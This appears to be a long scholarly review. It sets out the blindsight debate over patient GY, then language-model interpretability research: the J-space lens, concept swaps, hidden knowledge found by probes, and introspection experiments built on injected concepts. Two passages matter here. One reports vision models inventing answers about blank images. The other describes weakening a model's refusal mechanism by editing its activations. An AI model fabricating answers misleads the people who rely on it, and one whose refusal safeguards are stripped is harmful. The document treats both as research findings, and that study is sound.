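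The clearest support for the first prediction comes from Stoerig and Barth (2001), who flashed bright white spots across GY's visual field and told him to press a button when he saw something. He pressed for almost none of the spots on his blind side, but when they told him to press when he was aware of something, he responded across large parts of that side. Another patient, EY, had responded the same way to a similar change of wording. Kentridge and colleagues found that telling GY where a black disc might appear could also lead him to report awareness. At two positions he then chose the correct interval on 97% and 98% of trials and reported awareness on 62% and 65%, and he said he was "seeing a lot".

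For the second prediction, Phillips uses an experiment by Zeki and ffytche, who asked GY on each trial to report the direction of a movement and any awareness of it. In most blocks of fifty trials, GY either reported no awareness and performed at chance, or reported some awareness and performed better. But in a small group of blocks, he reported no awareness and still performed well above chance. Phillips follows Azzopardi and Cowey in suggesting that GY had stopped reporting faint impressions because he was bored. That is possible, but nobody measured his boredom, and defenders of unconscious vision would choose these same blocks as evidence.

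GY's descriptions give some idea of what the experience might be like. He compared a moving stimulus to "a black shadow moving on a black background". On another occasion he said that his awareness score for faint stimuli should be minus one or minus two, which makes sense only if some of what he called unawareness was very faint awareness. Stoerig and Barth also created a low-contrast moving texture that, when shown in his good field, he accepted as a match for a moving bar in his blind field. He performed similarly with both stimuli when judging orientation and direction.

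His ability to tell colours apart has a similarly modest basis. Alexander and Cowey found in 2010 that he could name a patch as red or green almost perfectly when it appeared suddenly, and he said that red gave him a stronger feeling. He could not do this when they uncovered the patch slowly. In another test he scored 92% with red and blue, but only 48% when he kept his eyes closed until after the colour had appeared. He was apparently responding to how strongly each change stood out, not to its colour.

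If this is what GY's blind field is like, he had some reason to deny seeing. He could not make out objects, shapes or colours there, and being asked whether he saw anything prompts a comparison with his good field. Phillips adds that GY had thought of himself as blind on that side since childhood, read the papers about himself and appeared in documentaries, and that his scientific importance depended on his vision being unconscious. All this may have given him reason to be cautious, but there is no direct evidence that it influenced his answers.

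### Michel and Lau's reply

Michel and Lau accept that patients are aware of some stimuli in the blind field. They claim only that awareness can be much poorer than one would expect from a patient's ability to discriminate. They consider the best evidence to be GY's responses to low-contrast stimuli of a single colour that are static or slow-moving. Results with fast or bright stimuli, which make up much of Phillips's case, do not refute their claim.

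They first argue that a vague feeling that something happened cannot explain a specific answer, because it gives a person no basis for choosing between two orientations. They suspect that patients who report being "aware" have learned to notice side effects of the stimulus, such as their own eye movements. This could explain why GY pressed so much more often when the question was about awareness rather than seeing.

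Phillips's account of salience can explain how GY tells stimuli apart in some tasks. If red produces a stronger feeling than green, GY can distinguish them by the strength of the feeling alone. He can't do this with two directions of movement or two orientations that stand out equally, so for those Phillips needs evidence that GY was aware of the direction or orientation itself. GY once said that he was sometimes aware of a motion without shape or colour, and could sometimes tell its orientation, but he was speaking generally, not about particular experimental trials.

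The second argument concerns the difference between 43% and 3% in the matched-performance experiment. Phillips holds that equal performance does not require equal experience. A colour-blind driver can respond to traffic lights as well as other drivers by using the position of the lit lamp instead of its colour. GY could therefore have had different experiences in his two fields and applied a different criterion to each. Michel and Lau reply that healthy people find it hard to keep separate criteria for different places. They add that even within the blind field, moving the same stimulus could change how often GY reported awareness without a matching change in performance. They argue that saying the experience became less visual at one position than at another merely restates the difference in his reports.

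That objection has force, but as Michel and Lau acknowledge, matched discrimination does not guarantee matched detection. Two stimuli can be easy to tell apart but hard to distinguish from a blank. GY might therefore have reported fewer stimuli on the blind side because he detected fewer. Phillips cannot easily use this explanation, since he attributes GY's poor yes-no sensitivity to an unstable criterion, not to a real loss of detection. Michel and Lau can use it because they regard impaired detection as part of lacking awareness.

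### Two meanings of the criterion

The main disagreement is about what a high criterion means. Phillips treats it as a decision about what to say. Michel and Lau propose that there is also a perceptual criterion, a level of activity in the visual system below which a person experiences nothing. They point out that cells that respond to elephants sometimes fire when there is no elephant, without giving anyone a faint experience of one. In GY, signals from the blind field might stay below that level and still be strong enough to guide a choice between two alternatives.

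Signal detection theory cannot distinguish these possibilities, because a change in either criterion has the same effect on hits and false alarms. Michel and Lau therefore look for other evidence that a criterion can be perceptual. In one experiment, researchers shifted the criterion of mice, with little effect on their sensitivity, by altering the activity of cells in the primary visual cortex. They did this unpredictably from one presentation to the next, too quickly for the mice to have adopted a new strategy. Some visual illusions in people also appear in the data as a change of criterion, even though the stimulus looks different to them.

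Phillips anticipated this proposal in the 2021 article. He doubts that there is a separate perceptual criterion, and prefers an explanation that needs only one kind of criterion. More importantly, he argues that the known influences on patients' reports, such as replacing "see" with "aware" in the instructions or offering four answers instead of two, should change what a patient is willing to say and not what he experiences.

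This argument is strong for reports that change, such as GY's button presses and GR's ratings, although the mouse experiment shows that not every change of criterion is a change in willingness to respond. The argument does not cover stimuli that a patient discriminates well but never reports under any wording, and Phillips says there is no evidence that such stimuli exist. The most useful experiment would therefore have a patient like GY use a graded scale to report the static, low-contrast targets that Michel and Lau consider their best case. If he performed well but still chose the lowest level on almost every trial, that would be strong evidence against Phillips's explanation. If his ratings rose with his accuracy, as GR's did, Michel and Lau would lose their best examples.

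Michel and Lau also ask what could count as unconscious vision for someone who treats every criterion as a response criterion. Such a person will always attribute different reports to caution when two conditions have equal sensitivity. The proposed experiment partly answers this complaint, since a patient who has no incentive to be cautious and can choose from several mild answers would be hard to describe as merely reluctant.

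### Work since the exchange

Brogaard and Gatzia accept that GY had conscious feelings when he discriminated colours, but deny that these were experiences of colour. They compare him to someone at a football match who sees fans' blue and yellow face paint and infers that they are Swedish. They think GY similarly noticed a feeling and inferred the colour. The comparison fits Alexander and Cowey's results well, but accepting it means abandoning much of the original claim. If GY relied on a conscious feeling to choose between red and green, he was not discriminating them without any awareness, and the dispute is only about whether the feeling was visual.

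Kronemer, Gobo and colleagues (2025), in *Eye metrics often reflect visual conscious awareness, conscious content, and neural processing*, looked for a measure of awareness that does not depend on what patients say. They tested eight people with damage to the visual pathways. They recorded pupil size, blinks and microsaccades, which are tiny eye movements people make while trying to keep their gaze still. The patients had to press a key whenever they perceived a red target, however faintly, and described their experiences.

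All eight patients reported at least a few experiences in the blind field. Four did so on more than 10% of trials. One of these, P4, said, "I could sense there was movement," but added that he could not see anything. His key presses showed no sign of this awareness until the experimenters adapted the task. The other four rarely reported anything, and some of their experiences may have occurred when eye movements brought the image into the good field.

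Kronemer and colleagues found eye responses to the targets in all four patients who often reported awareness, and in only one of the four who did not. The results favour Phillips to the extent that complete absence of experience was rare and a key press could miss awareness a patient could describe. They are less relevant to Michel and Lau's narrower claim, because the patients who reported little awareness did not have to make forced choices about the unseen targets, so it is unknown whether they would have done well.

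P5 was the exception. She reported faint shadows or a red tint on only about twelve occasions, but her eyes responded to the targets. She may have had experiences that she did not report, or her eyes may have responded to targets that she did not experience. Eye responses cannot settle which is true, because researchers accept them as signs of awareness on the grounds that they usually accompany reports of it, and here the two disagree.

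How one interprets blindsight also affects research on people with normal sight. Consciousness researchers often try to compare conditions in which the signal is equally strong but awareness differs. Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Is Signal Strength a Confound in Consciousness Research?*, considers the worry that matching signal strength could remove the very thing they want to study. Taller people are people with longer bones, so it would make no sense to study the effects of height while holding bone length constant. If being conscious of something is just having a strong enough signal of it, holding the signal constant makes the same mistake. Michel and Lau answer that signal strength and consciousness dissociate in blindsight, which Schwitzgebel considers too simple a response. Their answer works only if GY's reports reflect a real difference in experience, so it cannot be used against someone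 like Phillips, who attributes those reports to caution.

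## A language model that uses information without routing it to its reports

The dispute about GY is hard to settle partly because nobody could change the signal from his blind field and see which of his responses changed. Researchers can run this kind of test on a language model such as Anthropic's Claude, because they can read and alter any number it computes while it runs. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) used this access in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* to find internal activity that Claude's reports depend on. They also found tasks in which Claude uses information without drawing on that activity.

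A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and passes it through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a result from the vector, sometimes using information from earlier tokens, and adds that result to the vector. Researchers call this running total the residual stream. After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector by a fixed matrix to score every token in its vocabulary, then chooses the next token from those scores. A concept such as "Spanish" often corresponds to a direction in the residual stream, so researchers can strengthen the concept by adding more of that direction.

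### The Jacobian lens

An older tool, the logit lens, applies the model's final matrix directly to a middle layer. In earlier layers it often produces nonsense, because later layers change the way the model encodes information. The Jacobian lens corrects for those changes. For each layer ℓ, Gurnee and colleagues calculate

J(ℓ) = average of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t)

Here h(ℓ, t) is the residual stream at layer ℓ and token t, and h(final, t′) is the residual stream at the last layer, at the same token or a later one. The derivative is a matrix, the Jacobian, which gives the change in each number at the end for a tiny change in each number in the middle. The average covers many token positions in 1,000 prompts. To read a layer, the researchers then compute

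scores = softmax(W · norm(J(ℓ) h(ℓ, t)))

where W is the model's final matrix, norm rescales the vector, and softmax turns the results into proportions that add up to 1. This produces a ranked list of the tokens that the activity tends to make the model say, now or later.

The averaging separates the words the model is poised to produce from those it happens to produce in one context. Suppose a small push along some direction raises the score for "spider" by 0.2 in all 1,000 prompts. It also raises the score for "eight" by 2 in the ten prompts about legs, but not in the others. A Jacobian from one of those ten prompts would rank "eight" first. Over all the prompts, the average effect is 0.2 for "spider" and 0.02 for "eight", so the lens labels the direction "spider".

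The lens provides one direction for every token in the vocabulary. There are more of these directions than dimensions in the residual stream, so some combination of them could reproduce almost any activity. But only about 25 are noticeably active at once, and Gurnee and colleagues define the J-space as the activity that a combination of so few directions can produce with non-negative weights. It accounts for at most 10% of the variation in the model's activity, beyond what random directions would explain. Its contents can be interpreted only from about 38% to 92% of the way through the layers. After that, the lens mostly shows the token the model is about to write.

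Hugging Face's *J-Space* (2026) applied the lens to Gemma 3 4B, a small open model from Google, with the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". "Spiders", which is not in the prompt, ranked first at layers 22 to 24 of 34, and words such as "legs" followed at layer 25.

### Swapping one concept for another

A word that the lens can read in a middle layer might still be a by-product that nothing later uses. To find out, Gurnee and colleagues swap one concept for another. If the residual stream h contains an amount a of the direction s for "Spanish" and an amount b of the direction f for "French", they replace it with

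h + (b − a)s + (a − b)f

This exchanges the two amounts and changes nothing else. When the model had chosen a sport but not yet named it, swapping soccer for rugby changed its output to "Rugby". This is not very surprising, because the lens selects directions for their effect on words. The effects on unspoken steps are more informative. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to give the number of legs on the animal that spins webs, swapping "spider" for "ant" changed its answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 two-step questions of this kind, the answer changed to match the swap 70% of the time.

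The researchers also tested whether swapping activity outside the J-space would change the model's reports as effectively. They derived a vector for each concept without using the lens, then split it into a part inside the J-space, which held only 6–7% of its variance, and the remainder. They scaled both parts to the same size before swapping them. Swapping the J-space part moved the new item into the model's five most likely answers on 59% of trials, compared with 5% for the remainder. Most of the model's information about a concept therefore lies outside the J-space, but its reports depend mainly on the small part inside.

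### Naming a language and continuing in it

In the experiment that most resembles the patients' dissociations, Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 passages in a language that the text never named. They asked the model to name the language, answer a question that depended on it, continue the passage, or say whether the passage changed language partway through. They then repeated each task while swapping the passage's language for another at the tokens of the question.

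When the language label for a Spanish passage was swapped to French, the model said the passage was in French. Its example of a famous author in that language changed from Gabriel García Márquez to Victor Hugo, its word for "hello" from "Hola" to "Bonjour", and the currency before the euro from the peseta to the franc. But it continued the passage in fluent Spanish. It also detected a French sentence inserted into the Spanish text, which it should have missed if it had compared that sentence with the swapped label. Across eight passages, the model's answers about the language followed the swap on essentially every trial, while its performance in continuing the text and detecting an inserted sentence hardly changed. Chance cannot plausibly explain so large a difference, even with only eight passages.

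The change in the language's name would be weak evidence on its own, because adding the "French" direction might simply push the model to say "French". That cannot easily explain why the model also answered "Bonjour" and Victor Hugo. The wrong answers were the ones that would have been right for a French passage, whereas damage to a fragile task should produce errors of many kinds. These tasks therefore do not seem to have been just more fragile than the others.

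The unaffected tasks are harder to interpret. The swap changed the question but not the passage, so the model could still use all the Spanish words in the passage. The label might have a small effect on the continuation that those words outweigh. However, the model could also have used those words to name the language, and it followed the label instead. The detection result is convincing only if the model also answers no when a passage contains no foreign sentence, because a model that answers yes by default would still do so after any swap.

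The word "Spanish" appeared in the lens about equally often in all four tasks, so finding a word in the J-space is not evidence that the model is using it for the current task. Only an intervention can establish that. The tasks also do not divide neatly into behaviour and report, since "yes, the language changes" is a report too. Under the same swap, the model correctly reported that the language changed but misidentified the main language.

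### Line breaks without a number

The model uses some information that does not appear in the J-space. To continue a text with fixed-width lines, a model must track the length of the current line. Gurnee and colleagues gave the model three tasks using eleven such texts. They also swapped numbers in the forties for numbers in the sixties. The table gives the results for one text.

| Task | Numbers in the lens | Normal output | Output after the swap |
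|---|---|---|---|
| Continue the text | None | Line break at about the right place | Same line break |
| State the length of the line | At 20 tokens | 46 | 65 |
| Give the first letter of that number | At more than 20 tokens | F | S |

The other texts gave similar results, and the model did all three tasks correctly almost every time. Numbers appeared in the J-space most often in the third task, although the model wrote no numbers in that task. The model evidently brought the count into the J-space because a further step required it.

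The swap left the line break unchanged, but this adds little to the evidence from the absence of numbers in the lens's output. The swap exchanges the amounts a and b, so it changes almost nothing when both are close to zero. The absence itself is good evidence, because the lens detected the count in the same text when a question required it. But the model needs only a rough measure of the remaining space to decide whether the next word fits, much as a patient needs less information to compare two objects than to name one. The experiment therefore shows that the model uses information about line length without the J-space, but not that this information includes the number 46 before anyone asks for it.

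Another experiment found that the model can represent a property of a text and the label for that property, each without the other. Gurnee and colleagues built probes, simple classifiers that read one property from the model's activity, for properties such as programming language and verb tense. They removed the part of each probe that lay in the J-space. Telling the model to imagine that some JavaScript code was Python made "python" much stronger in the J-space but barely moved the probe. Text that had the property moved the probe by three to six standard deviations, but the word "past" ranked far down the lens's list for a sentence in the past tense. This resembles the double dissociation between recognising a face and having a skin response to it, with the advantage that both results come from the same undamaged system.

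### Suppressing the J-space

Gurnee and colleagues also suppressed the J-space as a whole. They removed the ten most active J-space directions at every token across a band of layers, but spared directions for words the model was likely to say next. They then tested Sonnet 4.5 on fourteen tasks.

Even the heaviest suppression hardly affected the model's performance at answering multiple-choice knowledge questions, picking the odd one out, finding an answer in a passage, classifying sentiment or judging whether a sentence was acceptable English. But its accuracy on two-step questions fell almost to zero, and it became worse than Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, at translation, summaries, sonnets, analogies, trivia questions and decoding a simple cipher. Its performance on arithmetic word problems fell much less when it could write out its working, presumably because the text then held the intermediate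 results.

According to Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), the suppressed model "lost its higher-order cognitive functions". This description is too simple, because all five spared tasks supply the answer, either as one of a few options or somewhere in the text, while the impaired ones mostly require the model to produce it. Farah and her colleagues raised the same problem with free naming in extinction. The model did badly on trivia questions, which may need only one recalled fact, but well on multiple-choice questions. Giving it two-step questions with two answers to choose from would show how much of its loss comes from having to produce the answer. The arithmetic result, however, supports Anthropic's interpretation, because the model had to produce an answer whether or not it wrote out its working.

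Gurnee and colleagues admit that it is not always obvious which tasks need the J-space, and suggest that one could define a task as automatic for a model if it does not need it. But automatic tasks would then bypass the J-space by definition. The separation between the two kinds of task is also incomplete, since Hugging Face points out that suppressing the J-space more strongly or in later layers can make the model's text incoherent.

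### How the intact model differs from the patients

Gurnee and colleagues compare the line-length result with blindsight, because in both cases information guides behaviour without taking the form that reports draw on. But covert knowledge requires a failure to report the information on request. A person with blindsight still says he saw nothing when asked, whereas the intact model outputs 46. The model is more like a person writing by hand who starts a new line in time without counting letters, but could count them if asked. The experiment shows that the model has separate routes for using information and reporting it, but it does not show a loss of access.

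The language experiment is still relevant to the patients. Much of their behaviour has a simpler explanation, which is that a single signal is strong enough for priming or a good guess but too weak for a report. A weak signal cannot explain the experiment, because the passage was plainly in Spanish and the model continued it fluently. A system that learned to use language can therefore have separate routes for using information and reporting it, though this is not evidence that PH's or GY's brain has them. The model's two routes may also divide late, since both presumably depend on the same early processing of Spanish words. The account of face recognition in which the paths to naming and to emotion separate after a shared stage has the same structure.

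The model with the swap is closer to a patient, because its reports are wrong while its other behaviour still reflects the truth. But the researchers gave it a false label, whereas patients seem to have lost something. The model is more like the split-brain patient who explained his choice of a shovel by referring to the chicken claw that his speaking hemisphere had seen. A researcher could imitate prosopagnosia by removing "Spanish" without adding "French", then offering the model a choice of two languages. If it chose at chance but still wrote Spanish, it would have failed a fair direct test while still using the information.

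One experiment removed a concept without replacing it. It adapted the exclusion task that Esterman and colleagues gave to patients with neglect and that Persaud and Cowey gave to GY. The idea came from the neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who describe it in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), a set of three commentaries that Anthropic invited. The model read a sentence that implied a concept. After a sentence about croissants, the Louvre and a famous iron tower, for example, it was asked either to name the country described or to name a different one. The researchers kept the 63 items on which it did both well.

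After removal of the direction for the implied concept in the earlier layers of the J-space, the model could still name France, but it failed to avoid saying "France" about five times as often. Removing another concept of the same kind had a significantly smaller effect. Similarly, GY could choose a grating's location but could not reliably avoid it. The model's result shows that withholding an answer can require information that giving the answer does not. It is not evidence of unawareness, since the model named France correctly on request. Removing the implied concept's direction in later layers made the model less likely to say "France" in either task. The J-space therefore has different functions at different depths and is not a single store that either contains a concept or doesn't.

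### Whether the J-space is a global workspace

In global workspace theory, which Bernard Baars set out in 1988, the brain has many specialised processors that work in parallel and mostly without consciousness. Information becomes conscious when it enters a shared workspace of limited capacity, which broadcasts it to all the processors. Schacter's model has a similar structure, with a single awareness system that receives the output of separate modules. Dehaene, Naccache and Jean-Pierre Changeux developed a neural version in which neurons with long fibres broadcast the information. They predict that a stimulus entering the workspace will cause "ignition", a sudden and lasting spread of activity after about a quarter of a second, while one that does not enter will cause only a brief local response.

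Dehaene and Naccache call the discovery of the J-space a landmark in consciousness research because it provides a mechanistic version of their theory that researchers can test. They think the J-space emerged in training, without anyone designing it, because it is useful for flexible planning. They believe that being conscious of something is nothing more than having it enter such a workspace, so they see no barrier in principle to a conscious machine. They also list differences between Claude and the brain. Loops of activity keep a human thought going, whereas information in Claude moves only forward through the layers each time it produces a token. Claude also has no body and no lasting memory of events. Finally, 25 active directions seemed too many to them, since people can hold only three or four items in working memory.

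Later tests reduced this last difference. When the model read a list of unrelated words, only about six were in the J-space at any point, and only one or two in a single layer. Related words could all be present together, but they probably represented one shared category. Two tasks could also interfere with each other. When the model had to work out 3² − 2 in its J-space while copying a sentence, the answer ranked among the lens's top five words on 95% of trials, but on only 72% when the model also had to concentrate on an unrelated topic.

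To look for ignition, Gurnee and colleagues blended two country names in varying proportions and gave the model the blend as a single token. Activity in the early layers followed the proportions, but from about the start of the J-space's range it settled on one country or the other. Activity outside the J-space did this too, though slightly later and less sharply, so the effect is not specific to the J-space. The blend varied which country the model received, not the strength of the signal, whereas Dehaene and Naccache had proposed varying the strength, for example by showing an image at different contrasts. That test would be more relevant to blindsight, where researchers disagree about whether a weak signal produces a faint experience or none.

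In the second commentary, Patrick Butlin, Derek Shiller, Dillon Plunkett and Robert Long, who study whether AI systems could be conscious, find strong evidence that some models have a privileged set of representations that the models can report and use flexibly in reasoning. They are less sure that these representations form a unified stream, in which they compete for space, influence what enters next and act through shared mechanisms. A full workspace, as the theory defines it, would also have to connect specialised modules and broadcast to all of them, and Gurnee and colleagues do not claim to have found such modules.

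The difference between a set and a stream matters because the lens selects directions that promote words, and these directions may have little else in common. Some might help with arithmetic and others with stories, each through its own mechanism. The best evidence against this comes from attention heads, the components that carry information from one token to another. Gurnee and colleagues inserted concepts into the model's activity and disabled the 1% of heads that relayed J-space directions best. The model then reported the inserted concepts on 9% of trials instead of 54%, although its most likely next token changed at only 5% of positions. Butlin and colleagues consider this evidence inconclusive because Gurnee and colleagues chose the heads by their average scores, and each head may relay only part of the J-space.

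A privileged set of representations is enough to give a model separate routes for use and report. The language experiment requires only that the model's reports depend on representations it can do without when continuing the text. Evidence of a full workspace would strengthen the case for access consciousness in Block's sense, but Butlin and colleagues would remain highly uncertain about whether the model has experiences.

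### Single tokens and Nanda's replication

The lens has directions only for single tokens, and many concepts do not match a single token. "Photosynthesis" takes several tokens, so the lens shows only the fragment "phot". "Dog", "DOG" and the French "chien" may have separate directions even if the model treats them as one concept. Gurnee and colleagues built an alternative lens from the activity that precedes a chosen word in many passages. It found "photosynthesis", and when they used it to swap Tchaikovsky for Beethoven, the model changed the nationality of the composer of *Swan Lake* from Russian to German. A concept can therefore be missing from the original lens and still be available to the model for reasoning and report, so finding no word for it in the J-space is weak evidence that the model cannot report it, just as a patient never saying yes is weak evidence that the patient detected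 nothing.

Neel Nanda, who leads research on the internal workings of language models at Google DeepMind, wrote the third commentary. He is convinced that models keep intermediate results in a kind of working memory and that the lens gives useful but imperfect access to it. He takes no strong position on whether this is a global workspace. He and two junior colleagues repeated some of the experiments on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open-weight model. Swapping the item the model was about to report had a weak effect in the expected direction, and instructions to hold something in mind worked moderately well. The results with several languages and with misspelled words replicated, but those on planned rhymes and arithmetic did not, perhaps because of errors in the replication or because Qwen is less capable.

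The test with two-step questions only partly worked. Swapping the unspoken intermediate concept changed Qwen's answers, but swapping the answer itself always worked better. Nanda suspects that the questions were too easy and used closely related pairs such as France and Paris. If the direction for France already overlaps with the direction for Paris, swapping it can change the answer even if the model takes no intermediate step. The evidence for such a step was better in Sonnet 4.5, where swapping the intermediate concept took effect in earlier layers than swapping the answer.

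The Spanish and line-length experiments are the most direct evidence that a model can use information without routing it to its reports, but Nanda does not list them among his replications. Anthropic has published its code and prompts, so other laboratories can run both experiments on open models.

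## Internal states that language models do not report when asked

When Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude for the length of a line, it gave the number, so its line breaks are not an example of information it could not report. To find an example, researchers have to ask a model about a state and have independent evidence that the state is present. They can get this evidence by decoding the state from the model's activity or by putting it there themselves.

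### Probes and hidden factual knowledge

Probes, the simple classifiers that read a property from a model's activity, are often linear. To train a linear probe, researchers record the activity vector h for many examples whose labels they already know, such as correct and incorrect answers. They then fit a list of weights w and a constant b so that

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

is close to 1 for one label and close to 0 for the other. If the probe also works on new examples, the activity contains the information in a form that a weighted sum can extract. But the labels came from the researchers, and the model itself may never compute that sum.

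Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) used probes in *Inside-Out* to test whether language models contain facts that their answers do not reveal. For each question, they paired every correct answer with every incorrect one. They define knowledge, K, as the proportion of pairs in which the correct answer scores higher. An external score uses only the model's output probabilities, such as the probability that it writes the answer, or that it writes "True" when asked whether the answer is correct. The internal score is the probability a probe gives that the answer is correct. The paper defines a model as having hidden knowledge if K is higher with the internal score than with any external one.

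One of their questions was which company produces the Volvo B58. This is a bus made by Volvo, but BMW makes an engine called the B58. For Gemma 2 9B, a small Google model, two correct and four incorrect answers gave eight pairs to compare. The correct answer ranked higher in three pairs by the probability of writing each answer, in five by the probability of "True", and in all eight by the probe.

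Over about 1,700 questions and three small open models, K averaged 40% higher with the probe than with the best external score (57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama). In 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every incorrect one even though the model never wrote it in 1,000 attempts. An answer with a 0.3% chance on each attempt would appear at least once about 95% of the time, so most of these answers must have been even less likely.

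Part of the gap comes from the difficulty of producing an answer. In every comparison, the probability of "True" did better than the probability of writing the answer, much as patients with extinction do better when choosing between two names than when naming freely. The gap that remains is stronger evidence, but the comparison still favours the probe. Gekhman and colleagues trained the probe on labelled answers to other questions and chose the layer where it worked best, whereas the model had no such practice at judging answers. They kept the tested facts out of the training, so the probe cannot have learned them there. But it could have learned how to weigh the evidence for an answer, and the same practice might have helped the model.

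These results also don't show an effect on the model's own responses, which covert knowledge requires. When Gekhman and colleagues used the probe to choose among the 1,000 answers, accuracy rose from 21.2% to 23.7%, but the model did not make that choice. A correct answer that a model never writes and that changes nothing else it does is more like the activity in GK's fusiform gyrus when he missed a face, which had no known effect on his behaviour.

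### Answers about a blank image

Hong and Quan (2026), in *To See or To Please*, looked for information that changes a model's output. They asked each of nine vision-language models, which accept images as well as text, 1,000 questions about photographs, then repeated the questions with a black image in place of each photograph. They measured how much the black image raised the probability of statements such as "The image is completely black" and how much it changed the probabilities of the model's output. Then they checked whether the model answered anyway.

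In 28.1% of the 9,000 cases, the black image passed the threshold on both measures and the model still invented an answer. In 47.8%, the model refused or pointed out that the image was blank. Pixtral 12B invented answers in 72% of cases and Qwen3-VL-32B in fewer than 1%. Two annotators read a sample of the invented answers and agreed on 25, of which 20 contained no sign that the image had been blank.

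The 28.1% is a rough estimate of how common the pattern is, since other reasonable thresholds for the second measure give values from 14.7% to 35.8%. Earlier versions of the paper reported 75.9% because their test counted thousands of explicit refusals as invented answers.

A probe could tell black images from photographs with at least 99% accuracy in every model, and in eight of the nine it could do so from the first layer. Hong and Quan warn that this shows only that the activity registers the missing image, not that the model uses this signal when it produces its answer. They cite an experiment in which probes could decode the right answer from a model's middle layers even when its output was wrong, yet transplanting that activity had no effect on the output. The same warning applies to Gekhman and colleagues' probes, but it is stronger for black images because they differ from photographs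 in almost every pixel and can be told apart by brightness alone.

No one asked these models whether the image was blank, either. They answered questions such as how many dogs it showed, without mentioning that there was nothing to count. The rise in the probability of "The image is completely black" suggests that many of them would have said so if asked. Inventing an answer is a serious fault in a model, but it is different from denying that the image is blank.

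### Injecting a concept and asking about it

Lindsey (2025), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, asked models directly about states he had created in them. To obtain a pattern of activity for "bread", he recorded a model's activity at the end of the request "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average activity for other words. He told the model that he could inject "thoughts" into its activity and would do so on half the trials. Then he added the pattern to the residual stream and asked whether the model detected an injected thought and, if so, what it was about.

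When a concept was injected at the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named it on about 20% of trials. In 100 trials without an injection, the released Claude models never claimed to detect one. That result is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 3%, which is far below 20%.

Lindsey counts a model's report of an internal state as introspection only if the report is correct, depends causally on the state, and was not worked out by the model from reading its own earlier words. The report must also come from some internal recognition of the state and not just from a tendency to say the word. A pattern that makes a model say "bread" will also make it complete the sentence "I am thinking about" with "bread". Lindsey therefore required the model to say that it detected something before it named the concept, but admits that this is only indirect evidence of recognition.

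An injection might also make a model more likely to say yes to anything. Lindsey tested this by injecting the same patterns before unrelated questions whose answer was no, and found no increase in yes answers. But in *Detecting the Disturbance*, Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2026) found that injections increased the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B's preference for "yes" by almost exactly the same amount whether the question was about an injected thought or about whether people can breathe underwater without equipment. A lack of false alarms on trials without an injection cannot rule out this bias, because the injection itself causes it.

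Hahami and colleagues then gave the model a forced choice. They injected a concept into one of ten sentences and asked which one, so a general shift towards answering yes could not help. The model chose correctly up to 88% of the time, where chance is 10%, but only when they injected the concept in the early layers. So it had information about the injection that the yes-no question could not reveal, as patients with blindsight sometimes do. This may not have been information about its own processing, however, because a disturbance in the early layers may have the same effect as a strange word in the text, and the model could have picked the odd sentence.

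### Noticing an anomaly without identifying it

Lindsey's best model still failed on about 80% of trials, and some failures in later experiments look like covert knowledge. For example, after an injection of "mirrors", Google's Gemma 3 27B said it detected nothing, then remarked on "the inherent limitations of self-perception". The concept seems to have influenced the remark after the denial. But a question about a model's own thoughts might prompt such a remark without any injection, so the example needs to be compared with trials that had none.

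*Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) repeated Lindsey's experiment with 821 concepts in two large open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. Depending on the layer, Qwen's answers reported an injection on 4% to 54% of the trials with coherent answers, but named the right concept on at most 14%. When the named concept was wrong, it was "apple" 74.8% of the time. "Apple" was also Llama's most common wrong answer, at 21.3%. Neither model produced a false positive, although there were only 30 control trials for Qwen and 50 for Llama.

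The models' wrong guesses tended to be common, concrete and pleasant words, whatever concept Lederman and Mahowald had injected. If the models had partial information about the concept, their wrong guesses should have been related to it, such as "toast" for "bread". Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect that something is unusual and then guess what it was. Even the correct names are weak evidence of recognition, since the injection makes the model more likely to say the word. The patients who chose the house without flames and said it was bigger may similarly have given a plausible reason for a choice whose cause they could not report.

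Priming results support treating detection and naming as separate abilities. In some trials, Lederman and Mahowald made the model appear to have said the concept word earlier in the conversation. This raised correct naming more than detection at every layer. In Qwen, naming rose by up to 17.7 percentage points, compared with 11.4 for detection.

The absence of false alarms makes the evidence for detection itself look stronger than it is. At one of the settings where Qwen seemed to detect injections well, it also said on 29% of trials that it felt as though it had hands, and on 16% that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It claimed to detect an injected thought more often than it made either of these claims, so a tendency to say yes may explain a good part of the effect, but not all of it.

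On trials where the models answered no, the middle layers often favoured "yes" over "no" 10 to 1,000 times as much as on control trials, but the later layers reversed this preference. The same injections lowered the preference for "yes" on ordinary questions. Some of the denials may therefore reflect a late stage that favours "no" rather than a lack of information.

### Sensitivity and criterion after weakening refusal

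Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, traced a stage in Gemma 3 27B that affects whether the model reports an injected concept. Some components promote the answer "no" by default, and an injected concept produces activity elsewhere that suppresses them. If this activity suppresses them enough, the model says that it detects something. This mechanism works much like a response criterion, except that researchers can see its parts.

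Macar and colleagues also weakened the model's general tendency to refuse requests by altering its activity. With fairly weak injections, the detection rate rose from 10.8% to 63.8% and the false alarm rate from 0% to 7.3%. They conclude that the mechanisms behind refusal inhibit true detection. Signal detection theory can show whether the altered model became better at telling injections from their absence or only more likely to say yes.

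For the altered model, z(0.638) is 0.35 and z(0.073) is −1.45, so

d′ = 0.35 + 1.45 = 1.81

c = −(0.35 − 1.45)/2 = 0.55

(The calculations here use unrounded z values.) For the original model, z(0.108) is −1.24, but z(0) is minus infinity, so d′ has no finite value. A common correction replaces zero false alarms with half of one, which makes the rate 0.5/n for n control trials. The result then depends on n:

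| Model | Control trials (n) | False-alarm rate used | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 10 | 5% | 0.41 | 1.44 |
| Original | 100 | 0.5% | 1.34 | 1.91 |
| Original | 1,000 | 0.05% | 2.05 | 2.26 |
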